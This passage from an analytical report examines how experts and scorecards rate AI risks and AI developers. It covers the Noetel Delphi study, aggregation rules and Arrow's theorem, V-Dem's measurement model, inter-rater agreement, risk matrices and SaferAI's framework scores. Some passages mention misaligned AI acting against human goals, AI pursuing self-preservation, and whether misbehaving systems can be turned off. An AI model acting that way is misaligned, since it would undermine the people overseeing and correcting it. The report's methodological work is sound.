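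Cooke had a part in both the method and its most favourable test, which is a reason for caution, although he and a colleague had opened the data from the earlier studies to other researchers, including critics. Such tests may also underrate performance weights, because they split a fixed set of questions. An expert who did badly on the held-back questions looks better on the rest, and so gets extra weight on the questions they got wrong. Testing on new questions would not have this effect.

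When experts rate AI developers, the larger problem is finding suitable seed questions. An organiser could ask what refusal rate a company's next model will achieve on a specific test, and learn the answer within weeks. But an expert who predicts refusal rates well may know little about the theft of model weights, and nobody can write seed questions about AI catastrophes that have never happened.

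### What 272 experts thought about 24 kinds of risk

The largest recent use of these methods for AI is the Delphi study reported by Noetel, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. They recruited people through invitations to specialists in a database, referrals from colleagues, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. The response rate for the invitations and referrals was 20 per cent. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. The 272 who qualified came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

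The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the previous round's answers along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. The researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert could put 50 points on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. The experts did this for two scenarios covering the next five years. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without further measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts also used five-point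 scales to rate how vulnerable different groups and industries were, and how much responsibility each group had.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5 per cent, but only five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The table gives the results for the five risks with the highest average severity.

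| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Share of experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not in the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
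| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Not in the top five |

The order within this group means little. The 95 per cent intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9 to 26.4 per cent) and power centralisation (12.1 to 24.8 per cent) overlap for most of their length.

"Catastrophe" also has a broad meaning here, covering more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and harms such as the global collapse of democracy. A figure of 21.5 per cent is therefore not a 21.5 per cent chance of mass death, and two experts who gave the same figure may have imagined different events. Readers also cannot add the figures for different risks to get a total, because the categories overlap and their scenarios may interact, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

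The difference between the scenarios is harder to interpret than the levels within each. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined tough licensing laws while another imagined better testing. The falls show that the experts expected reasonable efforts to help, but not which efforts they had in mind.

### Did the experts move closer together?

Noetel gives no measure of how far the answers moved between rounds, although someone else could calculate one from the public data. In one case from the comments, an expert read the others' reasons and changed education's rating from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems. Another expert, writing about failures of unreliable AI systems, read the comments and kept the same view. These cases show that the feedback could change experts' minds, but we can't tell from them how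 often it did.

The extent of agreement at the end is clearer. For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90 per cent of answers falling within one point of the median (the middle answer) and a majority choosing the median itself. The threshold for that majority is 60 per cent in the main text but 50 per cent in the supplement. Among ratings of how vulnerable AI users, developers and other groups are, 81 per cent of those with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met the criteria, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

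Noetel concludes that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Part of the difference in agreement could come from the criteria for consensus. The median can be 5, the top of the scale, only if about half the experts choose 5, which is already close to the majority needed for consensus, whereas a median of 3 can come from answers spread across the whole scale.

The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity, where experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is. More rounds might not have helped, because risks such as misaligned AI systems have no historical record that could show which side is right.

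### Why concern and catastrophe give different rankings

Experts rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for risks they said they knew. The number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For the question about concern, however, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030.

MIT's *Expert Concern Rankings* counts how often experts put a risk in their top three. It presents the results as "expert concern levels", but the researchers did not ask experts to rate their concern about each risk as low, moderate or high. The count ranks the risks but does not measure how worried experts are about any of them. A risk that every expert placed fourth would get no votes and come last.

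The count also depends on how the researchers divided up the risks. Disinformation, false information and loss of consensus reality (the loss of a shared understanding of facts) are three separate entries, so an expert worried about AI's effect on public debate could choose all three or only one. If experts had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 per cent of their lists. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent.

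Because everyone could answer, the same group judged all the risks, and an unusually pessimistic expert could not raise the position of one risk merely by being among its few raters. But many choices came from people with no special knowledge of the risk. Only 84 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, for example, and the others may have relied on the news. The estimates of catastrophe each come from people who know the subject, but a different group judged each risk. If specialists in cyberattacks are more pessimistic than specialists in discrimination, the ranking will reflect that as well as any difference in the risks. Comparing two risks only among experts who rated both would help check for this.

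The two rankings agree on some of the most serious risks. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities are among the top five concerns and have some of the highest estimates of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, has a catastrophe estimate of 16.6 per cent but is not among the top five concerns. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are among the top five concerns, but neither is among the five risks with the highest average severity. The largest gap that Noetel mentions is for overreliance on AI, which came eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. People may notice this harm every day without expecting it to kill a million people.

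Average severity also differs from the probability of catastrophe. Experts gave AI misalignment, where a system acts against human goals or values, about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, compared with 12.8 per cent for false information. Yet false information is in the top five for average severity and misalignment is not. The average treats the step from substantial to severe harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic, though the number of deaths rises from under a hundred to over a million. The probability of catastrophe is the most useful of the three figures for planning against disasters, while the concern ranking better shows what experts would put on an agenda.

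The experts rated general-purpose AI developers as a group highly responsible for nearly all the risks, but did not rate individual companies. MIT Sloan says the team will next examine the public documents of influential developers and other large companies to see whether the companies' responses are in proportion to the experts' concern.

### The choice of experts can change the answer

Noetel acknowledges that people who choose to answer a long survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The size of that effect is unknown, but another survey shows how much views can differ between groups. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for four of the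 statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AI systems that behave badly can always be turned off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

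A panel's average answer can change with its mix of experts, even if nobody changes their mind. If each member of a ten-person panel held their own group's average view, eight academics and two safety researchers would give the first statement an average of 2.93, almost exactly neutral. Two academics and eight safety researchers would give it 1.91, a clear rejection. The last statement is less sensitive to the mix, because all three groups tend to agree with it. An organiser therefore has most reason to worry about the mix when a question asks how large a risk is, rather than whether it deserves attention.

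These figures are rough. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied. Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, and most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge. All nine averages published for this group are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered these questions. The large gap on turning AI systems off may well be real, but its exact size is uncertain.

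Field also found that the least concerned people knew the least about ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. But people who already worry about AI could also know more because they have more reason to read about its dangers. Requiring panel members to know such concepts would probably make the panel better informed about the arguments, but it would also select people who find them convincing.

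There is no neutral way to choose experts that would remove this problem. Hemming and colleagues recommend a diverse group, partly because earlier research in conservation found that people could not tell in advance which experts would be reliable. An organiser can also decide beforehand how many experts to include from each profession, and publish each group's results separately. If safety researchers and industry engineers put the companies in the same order, the ranking doesn't depend on how many of each took part, even if one group is much more worried.

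### What a Delphi study of developers would need

To apply the method to companies, an organiser would first need to define the categories, because "How concerned are you about this company?" could refer to its current products, its plans or its honesty. The organiser might define "moderate concern" as a 1 to 5 per cent chance that the company's models contribute to an event with at least 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses, and would also have to specify whether stolen models and models in internal use count. It is easy to get such definitions wrong. In Noetel's study, the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts, but "severe" still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

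The experts would also need a shared evidence file that uses the same headings and cut-off date for every company and shows where a company has disclosed nothing. Without one, they would judge well-known companies on detailed knowledge and obscure ones on reputation. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets are a good starting point. To limit anchoring, the organiser could provide the original documents and test results in the first round and hold back earlier grades and other people's assessments until the experts have given their own estimates.

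Unlike in Noetel's study, every expert should rate every company, so that a harsh rater affects all the companies' ratings alike. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, enough for two questions about each of nine companies. Experts who work for a developer would need to declare it, and the organiser could recalculate the results without their ratings.

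Finally, the questions need a stated time span. Five years may suit questions about a broad kind of risk, but a developer can replace its models and change its safety policy several times in that time. Noetel's experts gave their last answers in November 2025, three months before Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally. For questions about companies, twelve months with fixed start and end dates would suit better. The organiser could then ask the same questions again the following year and, for experts who took part both times, report how their answers changed.

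## What happens when ordinal judgements are combined into one ranking?

A panel that has finished grading still needs a rule for turning its grades into a ranking, and the choice of rule can decide which company comes first. Suppose five experts grade two developers, X and Y:

| Developer | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | B | B | B | F | F |
| Y | C | C | C | C | C |

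The Future of Life Institute codes A, B, C, D and F as 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. With these values, Y has a higher mean than X, 2.0 to 1.8. But X has the higher median, a B to Y's C, and would win a vote because three of the five experts prefer it.

The results differ because of the two Fs. The mean includes the full three-point gap between each F and a B, but the median would still be a B if Experts 4 and 5 had given X a D, or even an A. Which rule is better depends on why they gave an F. If they know of a security failure that the others overlooked, the median leaves out the most important information on the panel. If they misread the grading scale, using the median prevents their mistake from lowering X's grade. Someone deciding whether to rely on X would learn more from "three Bs and two Fs" than from the mean or the median.

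### Why a B can count as 3 or as 3.5

Suppose the organiser counts a B as 3.5 and keeps the other codes the same. X's mean rises to 2.1 and X overtakes Y, though no expert has changed a grade. If a C counts as 2 and an F as 0, X leads whenever a B counts as more than 3.33.

Both codings are legitimate because the scale is ordinal and fixes no distances between grades. Stevens (1946) argues in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that any recoding that preserves the order is as good as the original. He judges a statistic by whether it still holds after such recoding. The median passes this test because the middle grade stays in the middle, but the mean generally does not.

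Stevens allowed averages of ordinal data, giving them a "pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to useful results, but warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Others think his scheme has had too much influence. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its users never answered the early criticisms and ignore decades of progress in data analysis. An organiser can make averages easier to defend by telling experts in advance what number each grade stands for. An expert who knows that a B counts as 3 and a C as 2 can grade with equal steps in mind, although it is hard to say what an equal step in "governance" would be.

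Counting how many experts gave each company a given grade or better, for every grade, shows whether the coding can affect the ranking. Three of the five experts gave X at least a B, and none gave Y a B or better. All five gave Y at least a C, but only three gave X at least a C. X leads at B and Y leads at C, so the coding can decide which company ranks higher. If one company were level or ahead at every grade, no coding that preserves the order of the grades could rank it lower.

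The same test works on the published domain letters of the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, with each company's six letters sorted from best to worst and compared position by position. In the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral, each company is level with or ahead of the next at all six positions, so no recoding of the letters could reverse any two companies. This order matches the index's ranking except that Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud on the published scores. However, the letters are averages of confidential grades, and outsiders cannot test how recoding those grades would affect the ranking.

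### Votes and points

An organiser can avoid codes by using only the order in which each expert ranks the companies. In pairwise majority voting, one company ranks above another if more experts prefer it. In a Borda count, a company gets one point from each expert for every company that expert ranks below it. With only X and Y to rank, X gets three points and Y gets two, the same as in the majority vote.

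Adding a weak third company can move Y ahead of X. Suppose all five experts give developer Z a D. Experts 1 to 3 then rank the companies X, Y, Z, while Experts 4 and 5 rank them Y, Z, X. X gets two points from each of the first three experts, for a total of six. Y gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the others, for a total of seven.

| Rule | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
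| Mean, B = 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Y |
| Mean, B = 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | X |
| Median | B | C | X |
| Pairwise majority | 3 votes | 2 votes | X |
| Borda count, X and Y only | 3 points | 2 points | X |
| Borda count with Z added | 6 points | 7 points | Y |

The new Borda result is defensible, because experts 4 and 5 placed X behind a company that everyone considers poor, which suggests that their objection to X is serious. But the result also depends on which companies the organiser includes, and that list changes from one edition of an index to the next. Experts can also manipulate a Borda count, since one who wants Y to win can put X last without believing that X is the worst.

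Pairwise voting has a different weakness, which is that it can produce a circle with no first place. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Suppose Expert 1 changes Z's grade from a D to an A, and nothing else changes. X still beats Y by three votes to two, and Y beats Z by four to one. But Z now beats X by three to two, with the votes of Experts 1, 4 and 5.

### What Arrow's theorem means for a panel

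The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid all such problems. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his five conditions, which for a panel would be:

- The rule works for any rankings the experts may submit.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If every expert puts one company above another, so does the rule.
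- No single expert's preferences always prevail.
- The order of any two companies depends only on how the experts rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two companies. Pairwise voting fails the second because it ranked X, Y and Z in a circle, and the Borda count fails the fifth because adding Z reversed the order of X and Y.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for all possible sets of rankings, but many actual sets can be combined without trouble, so a panel's ranking need not be arbitrary. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that pairwise voting always gives a ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences follow a common line. For example, the experts might place the companies on a line from the most closed to the most open. If each expert has an ideal degree of openness and trusts companies less the further they are from it in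 either direction, the votes cannot form a circle.

Arrow's proof also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that using grades instead can avoid his impossibility result. For example, X's median grade depends only on X's own grades, so it remains a B whether or not Z joins the list, and whether Expert 1 gives Z a D or an A. But comparing medians makes sense only if a B means about the same to every expert. Rankings don't require this, because each expert compares the companies by their own standard.

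Arrow's conditions also have nothing to do with accuracy. He studied how to combine preferences, while a panel rating AI developers is trying to find out something about the companies. A rule that met every condition would still give a wrong ranking if most of the experts were wrong.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

When the same reviewers grade every company, a strict reviewer lowers each company's average by about the same amount, so strictness has little effect on the differences between companies. It still has some effect because F is the lowest grade. A strict reviewer can turn a weak company's D into an F but can't lower the grade of a company that already has an F, so the gap between the two shrinks. This matters most at the bottom of the AI Safety Index, where many grades are Fs.

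Differences in how severely reviewers grade do not cancel out when scores are compared across domains with different reviewers, or across editions if a reviewer leaves. OpenAI's score of 2.28 in the latest edition was 0.02 short of a C+. If five reviewers graded each domain, a new reviewer who marked OpenAI one grade step (0.3) lower than their predecessor in two domains would lower its overall score by 0.02. Without the individual grades, outsiders cannot tell whether a change of reviewer affected the score in this way.

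Political scientists have worked on this problem for years. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, uses more than 4,000 experts to rate features of countries such as freedom from political killings. About five experts rate each country in each year on a typical question, and most rate only one country, so differences in how severely they rate do not cancel out when countries are compared. Many similar projects average the ratings, but Marquardt and Pemstein, who work on V-Dem's methods, warn that the mean may be inaccurate when experts differ in expertise or in how they read the scale.

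One of V-Dem's remedies is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary case that every expert can rate without special knowledge. For AI developers, a vignette might describe a company that publishes numerical danger thresholds and hires outside testers before each release, but lets its chief executive overrule the safety team. If one reviewer gives this company a B and another a D, they are applying different standards to the same facts. If the panel gives the imaginary company a B in one edition and a C in the next, the panel's standard has risen, and a real company whose grade fell by the same amount may not have changed.

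Vignettes take up experts' time and do not always work. The V–Dem project checks its vignettes after each update and replaces those that experts rank inconsistently (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026, *The V–Dem Measurement Model*). Vignettes about unnamed AI companies would also fail to show how reputation affects ratings, because a reviewer who is lenient towards an imaginary company may be harsh towards a real one with a bad reputation.

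### How V-Dem's model works

V-Dem's second remedy is a statistical model. It assumes that each case has a true level, z, on a continuous scale that nobody can observe. An expert perceives that level with some random error, whose typical size is σ, and reports a category according to personal thresholds, τ. The probability that the expert chooses category k is

F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

where F is usually the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probability that the perceived level falls between the thresholds on either side of the category.

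Suppose a company's true level is 0.5, and two reviewers each have a typical error of 0.5. The lenient reviewer gives at least a B to any company they judge to be above 0.2, while the strict one requires 0.8. The lenient reviewer then has a 73 per cent chance of giving the company a B or better, compared with 27 per cent for the strict one. A B from the strict reviewer is therefore better evidence that a company is good, and the model counts it as such.

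The analyst knows only the grades, so V-Dem's model estimates the true levels, the thresholds and the errors together. The information about thresholds comes from cases that several experts have rated, including vignettes and countries rated by experts who mainly study a different one. The model gives more weight to experts whose ratings fit well with their colleagues', so if four reviewers miss a danger and a fifth sees it, the model may treat the fifth as unreliable. Cooke's performance weights, by contrast, come from questions with known answers. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that V-Dem's model largely assumes that experts have no systematic biases other than differences in thresholds.

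With plain averages, the expert ratings of the Netherlands for freedom from political killings are so noisy that the margins of error for the Nazi occupation overlap with those for all other periods. The model clearly separates the occupation from the rest. But an early version, which used a standard neutral starting assumption, pulled the estimates for good years towards the middle of the scale. It even lowered the estimate for 2013–2014, the only period when all the experts agreed that the country was free from such killings. The project now starts from the experts' average ratings and uses the model to correct them where there is enough information.

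The model also treats a stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating as one observation. Otherwise, decades of identical ratings for a stable country would count as repeated agreement and make the experts look extremely reliable. A panel rating AI developers would need the same precaution if its members carried over grades from the previous edition.

Such a panel may be too small for the full model. The AI Safety Index allows 13 grades from A+ to F, which means 12 thresholds per reviewer, but each reviewer gives only nine grades in a domain. An analyst could use fewer categories and assume that reviewers' thresholds are similar, as V-Dem does for experts on the same country, but the results would depend heavily on that assumption. Vignettes would be easier to introduce. Regrading old evidence sheets would also have a precedent, since V-Dem asks new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950,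 1975 and 2000 so that they judge recent years against the same history as their colleagues.

### Measuring agreement

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is a common measure of inter-rater reliability. It compares the observed disagreement about each case, Dₒ, with the disagreement one would expect if the same grades had been handed out at random, Dₑ:

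α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative when they disagree more than chance would predict. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. Alpha can handle missing ratings, which is useful when some reviewers skip a domain.

In the ordinal version, the distance between two grades is the number of ratings between them plus half the ratings at each of the two grades. Together, X and Y received two Fs, five Cs and three Bs from the experts. The distance from F to B is therefore 1 + 5 + 1.5 = 7.5, and alpha uses its square, 56.25. Six of the ten pairs of experts disagree about X by that distance, so the average squared distance is 33.75 for X. It is zero for Y, which makes the average for the two companies 16.9. Among all 45 pairs of the ten ratings, regardless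 of company, the average is 15.6. Alpha is therefore 1 − 16.9/15.6, or about −0.08. It stays the same whether a B counts as 3 or as 3.5, because the calculation uses only the order of the grades and how many times each was given.

Alpha is low here although the experts agree perfectly about Y, so it helps to report agreement for each company too. Alpha also depends on how much the companies differ. Small disagreements can produce a low alpha if nine companies all deserve about a C, but would hardly affect it if the companies ranged from A to F. A strict reviewer who puts the companies in the same order as everyone else also lowers alpha, even though the ranking is unaffected. Alpha can reach 1 when five reviewers all believe the same misleading company document.

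### How large is the margin of error?

The standard error of an average shows how far it would typically be from the average of a very large panel of similar reviewers. To calculate it, one needs the standard deviation of the grades, a measure of their spread. The AI Safety Index keeps individual grades confidential, so any figure for it rests on an assumption. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.7, which is about the spread of the grades B, B-, C, C- and D+. With five reviewers per domain and six independent domains, the standard errors are:

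- one domain: 0.7/√5 = 0.31
- overall score: 0.31/√6 = 0.13
- difference between two companies' overall scores: 0.13 × √2 = 0.18

By the usual 95 per cent standard, two companies' scores then need to differ by about 0.35 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the index are larger than that: Anthropic and OpenAI (0.38), Google DeepMind and Meta (0.69), and Meta and Z.ai (0.44). OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind (0.27) is smaller, as are the four gaps within the last five companies.

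The true margin could be smaller or larger. If half of the variance in the grades comes from how severely each reviewer grades, which largely cancels when the same reviewers grade both companies, the standard error of a difference falls to 0.13. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind would then just pass the test. But the domains may not be independent, because a reviewer who distrusts a company may mark it down in all of them. In the extreme case, where the same five reviewers grade all six domains and each repeats the same error in every domain, averaging the domains doesn't help. The standard error would then be 0.44, and none of the gaps between companies next to each other in the ranking would pass. None of these figures account for errors that all reviewers share, such as those from a misleading evidence sheet.

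V-Dem publishes a margin of error with every estimate and treats two scores as different if their 68 per cent intervals do not overlap. With a standard error of 0.13, the scores must differ by about 0.26. This test is fairly loose, since two equally good companies would score at least that far apart about one time in six, but readers can use the published margins to apply a stricter one. The Future of Life Institute could also publish margins of error without revealing how any individual reviewer voted.

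### Risk matrices and false precision

Combining judgements can also go wrong when only one expert is involved. In a risk matrix, an assessor puts a risk into one category for likelihood and another for severity, and a table converts the two categories into a priority such as low, medium or high. Many organisations use risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) points out that little research has rigorously tested whether they improve decisions, and argues that they can make decisions worse.

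Combining ordinal ratings in a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix rates a yearly probability of 1 to 10 per cent as "medium" and anything above that as "high", and rates 100 to 1,000 deaths as "medium" severity. Hazard X has an 11 per cent chance of causing an accident with 110 deaths, and hazard Y a 9 per cent chance of causing one with 900. X gets a high priority because its likelihood is high and its severity medium, while Y is medium on both and gets a medium priority. But the expected number of deaths is about 12 for X and 81 for Y. X ranks first because its probability is just above the boundary for "high", while both severities fall in the same category even though Y's is much greater.

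*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of Cox's examples of such a reversal, involving fuel leakage and a US military standard. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, because very different risks end up in the same cell. Matrices do worst when likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, and can then be less useful than choosing at random. AI risks often fit this pattern, since chatbots give bad advice every day and the feared catastrophes have never happened.

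Better matrix design only partly helps. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains that a matrix's ranking can agree with the quantitative one only under certain conditions. At a minimum, every risk rated high must be larger than every risk rated low. A high cell therefore cannot share an edge with a low cell, because somewhere along that edge a risk on the low side would be larger than one on the high side. The matrix for X and Y could meet this requirement and still reverse them, because one is rated high and the other medium, and the requirement only compares high with low.

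Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths is clearly better than using a matrix if the assessor knows both, but assessors of AI developers usually don't. An expert who thinks a catastrophe is more likely at X than at Y may have no basis for saying 0.4 per cent rather than 4 per cent. A figure of 0.4 per cent would look like a measurement, and other people could use it in their calculations. By rating X "higher concern", the expert expresses only what they believe. That rating may also be enough for the decision, for instance if a regulator has time to inspect only one of the two companies.

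An expert can express uncertainty with a range instead of an ordinal grade. A range such as "between 0.1 and 5 per cent" avoids false precision, and other people can combine it with an estimate of the harm, which they cannot safely do with "medium". Ordinal grades are easier to defend for qualities without a natural unit, such as whether employees feel safe reporting a problem. A reviewer can reasonably judge that employees feel safer at one developer than at another, even though there is no true percentage to estimate.

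## What do scores based on published practices measure?

Analysts who use a rubric split the broad question of how well a company manages risk into many narrow ones about its documents, such as whether the company has put a named executive in charge of risk. One of the most detailed examples is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at the non-profit SaferAI released in December 2025 and have since revised. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the framework where they found relevant ones.

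### From a company's text to a score

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers finding dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers deciding how much risk is acceptable and which signs would show that a model exceeds it. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

For each criterion, the analysts choose one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A company scores 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 if it gives limited information, 50 if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 if it meets the highest possible standard. The analysts score a firm promise higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

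One criterion requires a company to state its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, at least in words. Amazon's framework describes model capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". Its threshold for weapons of mass destruction is a model that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one. The analysts found no explicit maximum but read the thresholds as an implicit one, and gave Amazon 25 per cent. Meta received 75 per cent for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. xAI received 50 per cent because it gave a figure, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, for misuse but not for loss of control over an AI system. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it and received 10 per cent.

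This criterion makes up about 2.3 per cent of the total, so Amazon's score of 25 per cent on it adds about 0.6 percentage points to its overall score of 18 per cent. Full marks would have added about 2.3.

One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions, and another for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team continued until few disagreements remained. The study's account of its method includes no measure of inter-rater reliability. One can't be calculated from the final scores, because the reviewers worked from their colleagues' scores and may have anchored on them. A better test would be to have two people score a few frameworks separately and publish both sets of scores.

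### Why the best possible score among peers is 54 per cent

Overall scores range from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
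| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the same twelve frameworks. METR is the non-profit that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Six other companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so. The analysts left them out, so a company that publishes a poor framework can look worse than one that breaks its promise to publish any. If the analysts had given all six a zero, the median would have been 13.5 per cent.

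Scores are low partly because the analysts took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. They call the standard aspirational. To see what is feasible now, they calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matches the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median, mostly by adopting promises that some competitor has already made.

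That figure is probably somewhat too high. Taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also picks out cases where the analysts were too generous. Companies outside the leading five hold the top score on 16 criteria, and they may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out. One of them is G42, from the United Arab Emirates, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, as the study discloses. This matters more for G42's own third place than for the ceiling, which would still be about 52 per cent without G42.

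The imaginary company does best on governance, at 75 per cent, and worst on risk analysis, at 39. The study suggests that developers could adopt good governance practices from banks and nuclear operators, but that good methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. That is plausible, since risk committees are much older than numerical limits on the risk of losing control of an AI system. But a different researcher made the first governance scores, and may have been readier to give very high and very low ones. This researcher was not more generous overall, since the median for governance is about the same as for the other dimensions.

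### SaferAI's ratings over time

SaferAI has rated AI companies since October 2024. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and rated none of them better than "weak". The revised study gives these companies 34, 33, 21, 20 and 16 per cent respectively. Both sets of scores come from SaferAI, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

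Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored higher in the first edition, when SaferAI read all public documents, including system cards and research papers. It now reads only the frameworks, because large companies publish much more than small ones and a research paper may describe something the company no longer does. The two companies' scores may therefore have fallen partly because SaferAI changed which documents it reads.

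The later changes are easier to trace. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, which lowered its scores on several criteria. Such changes don't always show in the total. Google DeepMind's stayed at 20 per cent, even though the study lists five changes to its framework that lowered individual scores. For example, the company had defined one danger threshold partly as doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, but now refers only to "substantially accelerating" it.

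The scores are also out of date for some companies. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 it published version 3, which no longer contains its promise to pause unilaterally if it lacks adequate safeguards. That promise is one criterion, worth 3.25 per cent of the total, and Anthropic scored 50 per cent on it. If the analysts now lowered that score to zero and changed nothing else, Anthropic would lose 1.6 points and fall just behind OpenAI. Readers who consider the promise the most important part of the policy will find that loss far too small.

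### Scorecards with a different scope

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose, giving one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics such as training data and computing power. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports and discussed the scores with them. Developers disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Much of the increase therefore came from companies disclosing information in response to the index, which made them more transparent but not necessarily safer.

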